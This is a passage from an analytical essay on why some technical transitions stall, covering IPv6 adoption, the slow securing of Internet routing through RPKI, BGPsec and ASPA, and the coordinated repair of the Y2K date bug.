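| APNIC | Users able to fetch a test item over IPv6, weighted by each country's Internet population | 42% |
| Cloudflare | Requests to the websites it serves | 40.1% |
| AMS-IX | Traffic that crosses one exchange | 8% |

APNIC runs its test inside online advertisements. Google decides where they appear, so on a given day there may be many samples from Egypt and few from South America. APNIC corrects for this by weighting each country's result by its number of Internet users, and thinks this is probably why its total is lower than Google's. The weighting can't be the whole explanation in China's case. A reader points out under APNIC's post that Google's figures leave China out, and Huston puts IPv6 in China at 54% of users, which would raise APNIC's total.

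Cloudflare counts requests rather than people, and covers many sites besides Google's. IPv6's share of traffic at Internet exchanges is low partly because Google and other large content companies keep copies of popular videos inside Internet providers' networks. A video may cross an exchange once, then reach thousands of viewers without crossing it again. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, reports an IPv6 share of about 10% at an exchange in Seattle and describes Google's figure as people looking at YouTube.

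Even people who have IPv6 often use IPv4. Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann recorded traffic for nine months in five Los Angeles homes with both protocols. In one home, IPv6 carried 11% of the traffic on one day and 91% on another, and a single app could cause a swing that large. They also tried to load the 100,000 most popular websites in a browser and follow five links on each. About 82,000 loaded. Of these, 58% had only IPv4, and another 30% offered IPv6 but relied on some image, script or other item that didn't. Only 12% worked completely without IPv4.

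The number of separate decisions matters here, as it did with Heartbleed. Amazon added IPv6 to two of its cloud services in 2016. It turned IPv6 on automatically for CloudFront, which delivers web content, and 71% of the customer sites in Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann's study were ready for it. Customers of S3, its storage service, had to change the web addresses they used, and only 0.4% of their sites were ready. The study also found that adding IPv6 to about 500 of the most widely used IPv4-only items would complete the move for roughly 6,000 websites without any work by their owners.

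### Countries and mandates

A shortage of addresses explains why India adopted IPv6 quickly, but it doesn't explain the pace of adoption in much of Europe. The table combines Ford's adoption figures with Huston's address counts, which are based on where the address holders are registered.

| Country | IPv4 addresses per person | Users on IPv6 |
|---|---|---|
| India | 0.03 | 72% |
| Spain | 0.68 | 10% |
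| Italy | 0.93 | 17% |
| France | 1.26 | 73% |

Spain has about half as many IPv4 addresses per person as France, yet its IPv6 share is one-seventh as large. APNIC attributes uneven adoption to individual providers' investment decisions. Providers that had spent heavily on IPv4 wanted to get the most out of it, while newer ones could build on IPv6 from the start. In a country with a few large providers, the decisions of two or three can determine the national IPv6 share.

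Governments have tried to influence those decisions. In 2020 the US Office of Management and Budget ordered the federal government to complete its move to IPv6. ARIN's *The Nine Lives of an Early Adopter* describes how ESnet, the Department of Energy's research network, has run two floors of its offices on IPv6 alone for nearly six years. Removing IPv4 exposed gaps in software, hardware and documentation that dual-stack machines would have hidden by quietly falling back to IPv4 when IPv6 failed. ESnet could then report specific faults to its vendors.

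At the meeting where ESnet's engineers spoke, a member of ARIN's advisory council said that the US government now rejects bids from vendors that can't show they support IPv6. Other customers may benefit when those vendors improve their products, but the government can't put the same pressure on home broadband providers. Huston found in October 2024 that IPv6 use in the US had been flat since mid-2019, so the first four years of the federal mandate had no visible effect on use by the general public.

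More than 50 countries now require or encourage IPv6. APNIC's *Three of the best* mentions that China has an expert committee for promoting large-scale deployment. The share of Chinese users with IPv6 rose from 32% at the start of 2024 to 54% at the end of 2025. The policy probably helped, but China has only 0.24 IPv4 addresses per person, so its network operators also had their own reasons to move.

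### Did everyone want it?

Most engineers would have preferred an Internet with enough addresses, and the IETF had agreed on a format by 1994. But many operators were like West, the bank whose switching cost exceeded its gain. In November 2025, a contributor to the NANOG mailing list, a forum for North American operators, wrote that very few of their customers cared about IPv6 and that some vendors still released features for IPv4 first. In June 2025, another contributor reported routinely hearing the argument that "we have plenty of v4 space left". These are only individual remarks, but the adoption figures are consistent with them.

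The move to IPv6 has therefore been an assurance problem for some operators, while for others it hasn't been worth the effort. Early on, an app maker or a provider could reasonably say it would support IPv6 once the rest did. The old firm with 65,536 addresses has no such reason to follow, because it gains nothing when the others move.

### Does the move have to finish?

Huston argues that the move to IPv6 may not finish. In 2024 he drew a straight line through almost five years of adoption data, and it reached 100% in late 2045. He stresses that the line assumes only that the future will resemble the recent past. He also asks why anyone would pay to give every device its own address again if the Internet can by then have run for thirty years without doing so.

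His explanation is that the internet now uses names for much of what it once used addresses for. A browser sends the server the name of the site it is requesting, so many sites can share one address. Content companies keep copies of their material close to users and use domain names to direct each user to a nearby copy. A company that works this way needs few addresses, and neither it nor its customers have much reason to care which protocol carries the data.

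In *Commentary on IPv6 slowdowns*, Gert Döring, who has worked with IPv6 since 1997, replies that Huston measures only the part of the Internet that people reach through a web browser. Each address-sharing (NAT) device adds delay and limits the number of connections, and when one is overloaded, parts of a web page fail to load. Providers pay heavily for these devices, while the websites that make them necessary by not supporting IPv6, such as GitHub in 2024, pay nothing. Jacobs reports that in Facebook's tests, IPv6 connections were 10% to 15% faster, although IPv6 was not designed to be faster. A reader of Huston's article objected that address sharing suits large web companies and makes almost every other use of the Internet harder. Huston answered that he partly shared the frustration, but that nobody was in charge of the outcome.

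Döring objects mainly to stopping halfway, because running both protocols means doing much of the work twice and going back to IPv4 alone is impossible. He points to T-Mobile USA and Meta, which use only IPv6 inside their networks and handle IPv4 at the edge. ESnet's engineers give similar advice, and report that IPv6 carries 80% to 90% of the high-energy physics traffic on their network. Unlike running both protocols, using only IPv6 internally benefits an operator whether or not others switch, because it no longer has to maintain IPv4 inside its network.

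However, the operator still needs IPv4 at the edge. Döring says that nobody can yet switch it off completely, so his examples show that moving can be worthwhile but don't contradict Huston's forecast of a very long transition. By January 2026 Huston was less comfortable with relying on NAT instead. He wrote that NAT can't absorb growth forever and that his guess, which he admitted was cynical, was a fragmented network. He also wrote that the transition could end quickly if enough services worked over IPv6 alone, because operators would no longer need IPv4 and holders of IPv4 addresses would rush to sell them as they lost value.

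In April 2026 a contributor to the NANOG mailing list proposed that the big technology companies agree to start dropping IPv4 at the edge of their networks around 1 January 2040. Anyone still using it would then have to pay for translation. The contributor thought the companies should do this but didn't expect them to.

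## Why is Internet routing only partly secured?

A network that secures its routing can still exchange traffic with every network that hasn't, so it doesn't need translators like the ones IPv6 adopters have to run. But it must keep accepting unprotected routing messages, and an attacker can send those as easily as anyone else.

### Why networks believe false routes

The Internet consists of separately run networks, such as those of Internet providers, cloud companies and universities. APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) counted 78,756 of them on 20 June 2026. Each has its own number and uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to. A neighbour that passes an announcement on adds its own number to the front, so the announcement lists the networks on the path.

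A network often hears several routes to the same block and has to choose one. Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013), in *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, describe the usual order of preference:

1. A route through a customer, which pays for the traffic, beats a route through a peer (a network that exchanges traffic for free). Either beats a route through a provider, which charges for it.
2. If routes are still tied, the shortest path wins.
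3. Internal criteria, such as geography, settle any remaining ties.

None of these steps checks whether an announcement is true. Suppose a bank's network and an attacker's network both announce the bank's block of addresses. A network three hops from the bank and two from the attacker will, other things being equal, send the attacker any traffic meant for the bank. If the attacker announces only part of the block, distance doesn't matter, because routers always use the most specific route they have.

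An attacker hijacked addresses in the Americas three times between 9 and 12 July 2025, according to APNIC (2026). The attacker had taken over the number of a network in Asia and used it to persuade a multinational provider to pass on the false announcements. These looked like any other routes from that provider to the networks that received them. The attacks were short, but three of the regional registries that hand out addresses had to work together to resolve them.

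### Signed origins

The holder of an address block can publish a signed record, called a Route Origin Authorisation (ROA), that names the network allowed to announce the block and sets the smallest piece of it that network may announce separately. ROAs are part of the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), in which the registries certify who holds which addresses. Networks that perform route origin validation download the records and compare each announcement with them. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) gives the results for February 2026.

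| Result | Meaning | Share of IPv4 routes | What a filtering network does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | The announcement matches a record | 60.3% | Accepts it |
| Not found | No record covers the block | 37.7% | Accepts it |
| Invalid | A record exists, but the announcement contradicts it | 2.0% | Rejects it |

A network that filters routes still has to accept those without a signed record, or it would lose more than a third of the Internet's routes. An attacker can therefore still hijack the addresses of anyone who hasn't signed one.

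Signing and filtering are separate jobs that different parties may do. The address holder signs, which takes little work. ARIN, the registry for North America and parts of the Caribbean, runs the technical side for 98% of the 8,403 organisations registered with it for RPKI (Gorman, 2026, *Routing Security Update*). About 15% of registered organisations have never created a record. Signing makes the holder's addresses harder to hijack, but only at networks that filter.

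A network operator pays for its own filtering and risks rejecting genuine routes. Filtering benefits the operator's users, because the network no longer sends their traffic to a hijacker. It also benefits the networks that get their routes from the operator, and the address holders whose traffic still reaches them. When only some networks have adopted the fix, a false origin can still succeed if either the address holder or the network choosing the route hasn't adopted it (Chan, Dash and colleagues, 2006, *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols*).

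Far fewer networks filter out invalid routes than sign records for their own addresses. APNIC found filtering at 26.6% of the points from which it tests. The effect is larger than that figure suggests, because a big provider that filters also protects the networks behind it. Kentik, a company that monitors network traffic, reports in *China Rolls out the ROAs* that invalid routes rarely spread beyond a third of the Internet, because many major networks reject them. Of the five registry regions, the ARIN region has the lowest share of valid IPv4 routes (52.5%, according to Hermoso's *Asia Pacific RPKI Update*) but the highest filtering rate (61.3%). A few large providers can raise a region's filtering rate quickly, whereas every address holder has to manage its own records.

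APNIC attributes the delay in filtering mainly to operators' fear of dropping genuine traffic. They have some reason to worry. *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* finds more than 7,000 invalid address blocks in the routing tables every day and traces 97% of them to misconfiguration, for example when a company leases addresses to another and the records don't match the lease. Most of what a filtering network rejects on an ordinary day therefore results from mistakes, and customers who lose a connection may well blame the network that filtered it. Operators see those complaints first, even though a rare hijack can do far more harm than a routine mistake.

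Signing routes also has risks once other networks reject routes that conflict with the signed records. Kentik reports that a mistake in creating a record for North Korea's four routes cut off the country's small Internet.

### Signed paths

Origin validation checks only which network is listed as the origin of an address block, so an attacker can get around it by lying about the rest of the path. The attacker's network claims to be directly connected to the bank's and announces the path "attacker, bank". The bank is the rightful origin, so the announcement passes the check.

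BGPsec closes this gap by having each network sign the announcement together with the number of the network it is sending it to. An attacker can't fake a connection to the bank because it can't produce the bank's signature for that connection. But the routers of every network on the path must sign the messages they send and check the signatures on those they receive, which may require new equipment. The bank and the networks trying to reach it benefit only if every network on the path has adopted BGPsec, because otherwise the announcement travels as ordinary BGP. If half of all networks adopted BGPsec at random, a path through four networks would be fully signed only about 6% of the time.

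Lychev and colleagues simulated what such a partial deployment would achieve. They used a September 2012 map of 39,056 networks and their commercial relationships, and assumed that origin validation was already in place. In each run, one network attacked another by falsely claiming a direct connection to it. They then calculated the share of other networks that would still choose a genuine route, and averaged the results over many pairs of attacker and target.

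Even without any signed paths, at least 60% of networks chose a genuine route on average. The attacker has to include the target in its false path, which makes the path one step longer than if it had claimed the addresses as its own, and longer paths attract fewer networks.

The extra security that signed paths provide depends on how operators rank a secure route against a cheaper or shorter one. Lychev and colleagues took the likely rankings from a survey of 100 operators and, for each ranking, calculated the most security that signed paths could add, regardless of which networks adopted them.

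| Where the operator ranks security | Operators choosing it | Most networks that could avoid the attack | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above everything else | 10% | Almost 100% | 40 points |
| Below cost, above path length | 20% | 89% | 29 points |
| Below cost and path length | 41% | 75% | 15 points |

The remaining operators didn't answer the question. With about half of all networks secured, including the 113 largest providers, the gain was about 24 points if operators ranked security first, but much smaller under the two rankings that most of them preferred. Under those two rankings, adopters gained less than 0.2 points when only the 13 best-connected providers and their customers at the edge of the Internet, together about a fifth of all networks, adopted.

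Networks drop many secure routes during attacks, when they need them. In one simulated attack, a web-hosting company has a signed route to the large provider Level 3 but pays for the traffic it sends that way. The attacker falsely claims a direct connection to Level 3, and this false route reaches the company through a peer, which charges nothing. Because the company ranks cost above security, it replaces the signed route with the false one. Lychev and colleagues call this a protocol downgrade attack.

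Adoption of path security by some networks can also make others less safe. In another example from the simulation, a Polish Internet provider has a genuine route of three steps to the music service Pandora and a false one of five steps, so it chooses the genuine one. Its own provider then adopts path security and switches to a signed route that is three steps longer. Although the Polish network has changed nothing itself, its genuine route now has six steps, so it chooses the false one and sends its traffic to the attacker.

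The researchers found this kind of harm to be fairly rare, and less common than the reverse, in which a neighbour's better choice protects a network that hasn't adopted. The harm never happens when every operator ranks security below cost and path length. Most operators prefer that ranking, but it improves security the least.

These figures probably overstate the benefit of signed paths, because they measure the gain on top of universal origin validation, and in 2026 most networks don't filter. An attacker who can still claim the bank's addresses directly doesn't need to forge a path. The figures may also be out of date, since the Internet has roughly twice as many networks as in 2012 and operators might now answer the survey differently.

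### Could adoption spread by itself?

Chan and colleagues used a simulation to test whether a few early adopters of a secure protocol could start a chain reaction. Each network adopts the protocol if doing so would protect enough additional traffic to justify the cost. Every adoption changes the benefit for the remaining networks, so the simulation recalculates until no more networks adopt.

Adoption was nearly all or nothing. In one set of runs, the 25 best-connected networks adopted a forerunner of BGPsec first. All the other networks followed if they were willing to adopt it to protect about 2.3% of their traffic, but almost none did if they required slightly more. A sharp threshold like this appeared in every version of the model. Starting with the best-connected networks worked much better than starting with US government or university networks, even when those groups were ten times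 larger.

The model assumes that every network's cost is the same relative to its size, and its threshold can't be converted into money, so it can't predict whether a real protocol will spread. A more serious objection, from Lychev and colleagues, is that earlier work of this kind assumes a secured network never accepts an insecure route, and so overstates how well early adopters would be protected in practice.

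Gill, Schapira and Goldberg (2011), in *Let the Market Drive Deployment*, tried to do without security as a motive. Their strategy has three parts:

1. Networks that adopt path security use it only to break ties between routes that are equally good in cost and length.
2. Providers handle most of the work for customers that carry no traffic for others. These make up 85% of all networks, and they would sign their own announcements without having to check anyone else's.
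3. Governments and industry groups persuade or pay a few well-connected networks to go first.

A provider that adopts the protection would then win some traffic from competitors that haven't, and because customers pay for traffic, the competitors would have to follow. In simulations with about 36,000 networks, five to ten early adopters were enough to start this process when costs were low, even if security influenced only 4% of routing decisions. But some providers could earn more by switching the protection off again, and in theory networks could keep turning it on and off forever.

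Randy Bush, a network engineer, thought the economics were naive. In a message that Gilmore (2011) quotes on the NANOG mailing list, Bush argued that carrying traffic for other providers often costs more than it earns, so providers have more often tried to get rid of traffic than to attract it. He expected operators to adopt routing security for the sake of security. Gilmore questioned Bush's supporting claim that some of the largest providers prefer peers to customers, because he had found the opposite in a small sample of routes. Goldberg (2011), in *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics*, replied that the work was about which strategy to use if the aim is to maximize adoption, and that networks could have many reasons to adopt.

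Schapira and Goldberg's later work with Lychev shows that the strategy provides little protection. Using security only to break ties between routes makes adoption easier, but this ranking also protects least. The largest providers are well placed to pressure others, but securing them first brings almost no protection. Lychev and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the next tier of providers, although securing the 13 largest of these still improved protection by only about one percentage point.

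### Signed lists of providers

Autonomous System Provider Authorisation (ASPA) is a lighter way to check paths. A network publishes a signed list of the providers it buys connections from. If the bank has published a list and an attacker announces the path "attacker, bank", a network that checks the list can see that the attacker isn't on it and reject the route.

This works even if only the bank and the network doing the checking have adopted ASPA. The attacker can still claim to be connected to one of the bank's real providers if that provider hasn't published a list, but this makes the false path longer, so fewer networks choose it. ASPA can also reveal route leaks, in which a network mistakenly passes one provider's routes on to another and attracts traffic it wasn't meant to carry. In an incident like the one in July 2025, a list published by the Asian network could have revealed that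 the multinational provider was an unexpected neighbour.

Publishing a list takes about as much work as publishing a ROA, but it makes a network's commercial relationships easier to see. Because some operators don't want to disclose their lists, Jiangou Zhan of Tsinghua University proposed at APNIC's conference that only trusted intermediaries should see them. Checking paths takes more work than signing, since it requires new router software. It benefits the users of the operator doing the checking and the networks whose lists are checked.

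ASPA resembles the lighter designs that Chan and colleagues compared with full path signing. In their more realistic model, where an attacker sees only the messages sent to it, a lighter design would have to cost at most about a tenth as much as full signing to spread as easily. ASPA may be that much cheaper for signers, because it needs no cryptography inside the router, but the cost of checking is less clear.

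### Why so many have signed origins and so few have listed providers

At the start of 2026, about 60% of routes had a valid origin, but only about 0.5% of networks had ASPA records, according to APNIC (2026). The two figures aren't strictly comparable because one counts routes and the other counts networks. Later figures are higher. For one of the two address types, the share of routes was 65.5% by 1 April, according to Gorman's figures from the monitor run by NIST, the US standards agency. For IPv4 routes, it was 66.6% on 20 June, according to APNIC's routing table report. On 26 July, 67.16% of address blocks had a ROA and 2.54% of networks had an ASPA record, according to a count by the network operator Hurricane Electric cited in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026).

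The adoption rule explains much of the difference. A signed record that nobody checks protects nothing, so neither kind has much stand-alone benefit.

| Job | What the operator gains now | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a ROA | Protection at every network that filters, including many of the largest | A little staff time |
| Filter invalid routes | Protection for its users when they contact addresses whose holders have signed | Risk of rejecting genuine routes |
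| Publish an ASPA record | Very little until more networks check | A little staff time, and disclosure of its providers |

An address holder that publishes a ROA today benefits from filters that other operators have already set up. Some providers also now require their customers to have ROAs, which Gorman lists among the reasons for growth. Someone who publishes an ASPA record in 2026 is mostly preparing for checks that don't happen yet. In January the standard was still a draft that might be published late in the year, and commercial router makers were reportedly still working on support for it.

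Part of the gap exists because ASPA is new. Networks in Europe and the Middle East could not readily publish ASPA records until 2025, and ARIN's members had full access by January 2026. The number of networks with a record grew quickly during 2025, from 87 to 556, but it is too early to tell whether ASPA will stall.

Chan and colleagues suggested splitting a secure protocol into stages, each worth adopting on its own, so that no operator has to make one large change. ROAs followed by ASPA come close to this. But each stage still requires operators both to publish records and to check routes against them, and with ROAs, checking is harder and has fallen well behind publishing.

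The share of signed routes doesn't always rise. Between 29 June and 26 July, holders signed about 15,000 more address blocks, but the routing table grew by 29,000, so the signed share fell slightly.

### Indonesia's exchange

In Indonesia, ROA coverage rose from under 1% in 2021 to over 90% in 2026. According to APNIC, coverage was just over 60% in early 2025 and reached 90.6% by the end of that year, with the sharpest increase between July and December.

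APNIC calls the decision by the Indonesian Internet Exchange, where nearly 800 networks trade traffic, to drop invalid routes a major "forcing function" behind the steep rise in coverage. But the same account says that dropping them made sense once coverage had reached 89% to 90%. If the exchange waited until then, enforcement began when the steep rise was nearly over, so enforcement itself can't have caused most of it. Operators may have signed their routes in anticipation, but APNIC doesn't say when the exchange announced the rule or began enforcing it.

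The rule also puts little direct pressure on operators who haven't signed. Their routes count as "not found", and a filter that drops only invalid routes lets them through. The rule mainly forces operators with incorrect records to fix them. Stronger pressure to sign could come from how the exchange treats newcomers, since the national registry's chair, Syarif Lumintarjo, describes valid ROAs in a slide as the "baseline trust metric for new peers".

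The registry had spent years persuading its members before the exchange acted. It ran workshops and social media campaigns, contacted members individually, and emailed them about how insecure their announcements were. This outreach probably did more than the filter to get coverage to 90%.

The exchange couldn't order every network in the country to filter routes, but it could refuse invalid routes at its own 15 interconnection points. It did so once few genuine routes would be lost. This protected hundreds of networks from invalid routes sent through the exchange. Yet APNIC measures filtering across Indonesia at only a little over 22%, perhaps because networks also receive routes over connections the exchange doesn't control.

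### China's registry

ROA coverage rose much faster in China. Kentik reports that it went from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026, after the national registry, CNNIC, began publishing records for the country's main Internet providers. CNNIC's records contained 2,336 individual authorisations on 1 April and 95,535 on 20 July. More than a fifth of the increase was for a single network, China Mobile's backbone.

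The effect showed up in worldwide figures. In APNIC's routing table reports, the share of IPv4 routes that were valid rose from 57.7% on 29 November 2025 to 59.4% on 14 February 2026, an increase of 1.7 percentage points in eleven weeks. Over the next eighteen weeks, which include the first part of China's rollout, it rose by more than seven points.

Kentik gives no official reason for the timing, but CNNIC had prepared for it. CNNIC (2026) lists a routing security forum in October 2025, a deployment guide, a test across several networks, and three training sessions in 2025 with at least 400 participants in total.

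Two events in May came too late to have started the rise. One was an agreement on training and infrastructure between APNIC and an exchange in Hangzhou, which APNIC (2026) announced on 15 May. The other was an alleged hijack. A contributor to the NANOG mailing list claimed that on 16 and 17 May a foreign network announced 3,948 address blocks belonging to Chinese carriers and other organisations. Nobody in the thread's later messages disputed that something had gone wrong, but the contributor and another member were still arguing over whether it was malicious or a mistake.

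China's central authority had an unusually easy job, because a few state-owned carriers hold most of the country's addresses and a registry can publish records without changing any routers. CNNIC could therefore do in months what took Indonesia's registry years of persuasion. The government would find it harder to make every network filter, because each one would have to change its equipment and deal with the genuine routes it lost.

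In 2011, Bush objected to RPKI mainly because it gives the registries, which don't run networks themselves, power over providers' routing. CNNIC's new authorisations include 438 that bar every network from announcing a particular address block. Address holders normally use these to protect blocks they aren't using, but the same tool could in principle make a block unreachable wherever networks filter.

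Governments also don't always use their authority on their own networks. According to Gorman's figures, ROAs cover only 6.9% of government address space in ARIN's region, compared with 48.1% of the space held by businesses and individuals. Kentik puts coverage in South Korea at close to zero.

China's records protect its addresses only at networks that filter, and many of those networks are abroad, where CNNIC has no authority. The records also don't stop Chinese networks from accepting false routes to other countries. Chinese operators would have to filter to prevent that, and in early 2026 filtering rates in much of Asia were 5% or lower.

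## Why was the Y2K bug fixed on time?

A firm that repaired its own date calculations could send out correct bills in January 2000 even if its competitors couldn't. By contrast, IPv6 adopters need a translator to reach everyone who hasn't switched, and signing a route works only if other networks check the signature. Owners fixing Y2K bugs had to work together only where their systems exchanged dates, or where they depended on the same suppliers, power stations and phone lines.

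### What two digits did

Early programmers stored 1965 as "65" because memory was expensive. In 1999, a program could calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as 99 − 65 = 34. In 2000, the same calculation would give 00 − 65 = −65. Some programs would stop at such a result, while others would pass wrong figures to the next program.

The fault appeared as soon as a program handled a date after 1999, which could happen well before the new year. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge University, was working for a bank in 1986 while it installed accounting software with two-digit years. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) recalls his boss predicting that 180-day deposits would break 180 days before the new century, then 90-day deposits, and finally ordinary accounts. In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2004) cites an estimate by the consultancy Gartner that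 35% of failures would come during 1999, about 10% on 1 January 2000 and the other 55% later in 2000.

Owners had four main ways to deal with a faulty system.

| Repair | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Four-digit years | Changing the programs and every stored date | The most work, and partners who receive the dates must change too |
| Windowing | Telling the program to read, say, 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050 and 51 to 99 as 1951 to 1999 | Fails for dates outside the hundred-year window |
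| Turning back the clock | Setting the machine to an earlier year | The machine shows the wrong date, and the fault remains |
| Replacement | Buying new equipment | Cost, but often the only choice when the fault is in a chip |

The owner of a system could do most of the Y2K repair alone. In a study of the US Air Force's Y2K work, the National Academies describe engineers running a power system in Uruguay who ran into the same problem in the late 1960s. They wanted to predict a river's flow from records that went back to 1890, but their database had room for only two digits of the year. They invented a code for the older years and didn't need anyone else's agreement to use it.

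### Why owners paid for their own repairs

In the adoption rule, the stand-alone benefit of repairing a firm's own billing or payroll was the loss the firm expected to avoid. Stuart Umpleby (2001) reports in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* that repairs usually cost less than 1% of a firm's operating revenue, while a firm that did nothing risked losing customers or going bankrupt. Adapting computers to the euro cost three to six times as much as these repairs.

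Suppose a firm has revenue of $100 million a year and repairs would cost $1 million. Whether the repairs are worthwhile depends on how long a failure would keep the firm from doing business.

| Length of the interruption | Revenue lost | Repair is worthwhile if the chance of failure exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| One day | $0.27 million | Never worthwhile |
| One week | $1.9 million | 52% |
| Three months | $25 million | 4% |

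A bank that couldn't run its accounts would have been in the bottom row, and a shop that could write receipts by hand for a day would have been in the top row. Either could decide without knowing what other firms were doing.

Banks stood to benefit from repairing their accounts long before most owners of affected systems acted. When Anderson's boss raised the problem, the directors had already approved the new software, and management refused to change it. He resigned in February 1987, and the bank later spent a huge amount of money on the repair. In January 1988, a US government standard recommended four-digit years for data exchanged between agencies. Yet in 1995 only three people were working on the bug at Air Force level, and one of them told the National Academies' researchers that they had felt like vacuum cleaner salesmen.

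When the failures were still ten years away, managers had reasons to delay repairs. They would be spending their current budget on a problem that a successor would face, in a system that might no longer be in use by then. Those reasons disappeared as the date approached. Because nobody could postpone 1 January 2000, it worked like a flag day (a date when all operators must switch together) that needed no agreement or enforcement.

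### Where one owner's repair wasn't enough

The National Academies describe the exchange of data between systems as the most difficult part of Y2K. Changing how one system wrote dates could break another system that nobody had touched. Windowing could cause a similar problem. Suppose a bank's program reads 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050, while an insurer's program reads only 00 to 30 that way. If a mortgage's end year is stored as "40", the bank's program reads it as 2040 and the insurer's reads it as 1940. Each program works on its own, but the two firms have to agree on a window or move to four-digit years together. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, warned that such mismatches might still appear after the new year.

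Firms also depended on each other's services. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which helped governments share information about the bug, said in its final report that repairs did a country limited good if a neighbour that supplied it could not function. As with Kunreuther and Heal's airlines, a careless neighbour made protection less worthwhile, but the effect was small as long as owners expected basic services to work. In July 1998, Anderson put the chance of serious national disruption in Britain, such as a long power cut, at roughly 5%. A firm that agreed, and assumed its repairs would be useless in that case, would have valued them only about 5% less.

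Large firms often dealt with unreliable suppliers by helping them. Umpleby learned at a conference of Y2K managers in January 2000 that multinational companies had started work early in every country where they operated. Shell ran training seminars and shared information about which systems were vulnerable. In Italy, the government's coordinator had no office, staff or budget for several months after his appointment in late 1998. When he began checking with the main utilities, they told him they had already fixed the problem. Umpleby tentatively suggests that multinationals had been working with the utilities and nobody had told the government. A company with a factory in Italy stood to lose so much from a power cut that it could justify helping the power company, even though other customers would benefit without contributing.

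### What governments and industries coordinated

President Clinton set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion on 4 February 1998, with John Koskinen, a former budget official, as chair. In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic*, Koskinen recalls that the council identified 25 areas outside the federal government where failures would cause serious trouble. The council asked trade associations to run a working group in each area with the relevant agency.

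The Senate Special Committee thought there was too little time to impose new rules, except in industries such as finance that regulators already supervised closely. The council therefore relied largely on persuasion and embarrassment. When Koskinen invited every state to send its Y2K coordinator to a meeting, governors without one quickly appointed one. Industries also assessed each other. Banks examined the phone companies, and the phone and power companies examined one another.

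Finance needed joint tests because a single share trade passes through several organisations' systems. Twenty-eight Wall Street firms held a trial run in July 1998. Almost 400 brokers, funds and service firms then joined the stock exchanges and clearing agencies in a full test that, according to the Journal of Accountancy, took six weekends in March and April 1999. Participants set their system dates to the last three days of December 1999 and to 3 January 2000, then entered and settled simulated trades. The SEC, the US securities regulator, announced that more than 97% of almost 260,000 expected results were correct and that there were only four actual Y2K errors.

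The industry's trade association said Y2K problems affected less than 1% of the results, so most of the shortfall probably had other causes. A broker testing alone could have checked its own programs, but not whether its trades would settle.

International coordination came later. About 120 countries sent delegates to a meeting at the United Nations in December 1998, though Koskinen told Congress that probably half of them weren't sure why they were there. The delegates saw the need for a coordinating body, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center opened under UN auspices and with World Bank money in February 1999, less than eleven months before 2000. Its staff sent bulletins about every ten days to more than 400 people in over 170 countries, supported dozens of regional conferences, and collected status reports from 159 countries around the date change. By a second UN meeting in June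 1999, nearly all of the more than 170 countries that attended had begun a serious national effort, according to the Senate Special Committee.

### Fear of lawsuits

A hospital that tested a heart monitor learned something useful to every other owner of that model, but it gained nothing by publishing the result and risked a lawsuit if the result was wrong. Manufacturers had the same worry. Staff at one US air base told the National Academies' researchers that vendors wouldn't say whether their products were safe, for fear of liability. Banks and phone companies told Koskinen that their lawyers had advised them not to exchange information with competitors because it might break antitrust law.

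The US Congress tried to remove these obstacles with the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act*, which became law on 19 October 1998. If a firm labelled a written statement as a readiness disclosure, opponents in most civil lawsuits couldn't use the statement to prove that its contents were true. Someone who sued over a false statement generally had to show that the firm had known it was false, had meant to deceive or had been reckless. The act also suspended antitrust law until July 2001 for firms that cooperated to prevent or correct Y2K failures, though not for price fixing, boycotts or dividing up markets.

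Koskinen says the law freed companies to tell each other where they were finding problems. He had lobbied for it, so he may overrate its effect. New Zealand passed a similar law in 1999. Ten days before the new year, the journalist Chris Barton (1999) reported that it had produced many vague statements. Firms still kept their results to themselves for fear of lawsuits and embarrassment, and independent auditors didn't want anyone to publish their names or findings. Both laws made it less risky to share results, but most of the benefit still went to others, so a firm that had finished its own tests could reasonably say as little as possible.

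A public body could have collected the results for everyone, but Britain's Medical Devices Agency, the government body responsible for the safety of medical equipment, refused to. In a December 1997 paper that Anderson quotes, the agency wrote that it would be "irresponsible to set up any sort of general clearing house" because it couldn't verify information about so many models and variants.

Hundreds of hospitals and medical schools therefore wrote separately to the same manufacturers, and Anderson describes the replies as evasive and unhelpful. If 300 hospitals each write to 50 manufacturers, they send 15,000 letters to obtain 50 sets of answers. The US Food and Drug Administration listed medical devices on a website with links to the manufacturers' own statements, which suggests that an agency could help without vouching for every device.

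### How much does coordination explain?

The staff of the International Y2K Cooperation Center wrote in their final report that the center "did not solve the Y2K problem" but made the work of those solving it more efficient. This account is believable because the staff had every reason to claim more credit. The dates also support it. According to the SEC, the securities industry's trade association said in late 1999 that its members had spent more than three years and about $5 billion preparing, which means they started more than a year before the President's Council existed.

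The money came mostly from the owners too. The International Y2K Cooperation Center estimates that private organisations spent $200 billion worldwide. Developing countries received a little over $100 million in direct aid and $169 million in World Bank loans, together about 0.13% of the private total.

These comparisons may understate what coordination achieved, because sharing information takes little effort and can save a great deal of work. At first, nobody knew which of the chips inside lifts, power plants and other equipment used dates. In late 1998 and early 1999, the expected failure rate was 2% to 3%. By the last quarter of 1999, tests pointed to 0.001%. For a million chips, this meant that the expected number of failures fell from at least 20,000 to 10. Once early testers had published which equipment was vulnerable, a power company that started late could go straight to those machines.

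The public also had an assurance problem that engineers could not fix. People have good reason to empty their bank accounts quickly if they expect a run on the bank, but little reason otherwise. Medicines posed a similar problem. Anderson advised a British medical practice that began giving many of its most vulnerable patients 90 days' supply of drugs instead of 30. This was sensible for one practice, but supplies would soon have run out if every practice had done it. In the last months of 1999, the international coordinators' main job became maintaining public confidence. At least one bank did run out of cash and close for a day, but there was no general panic.

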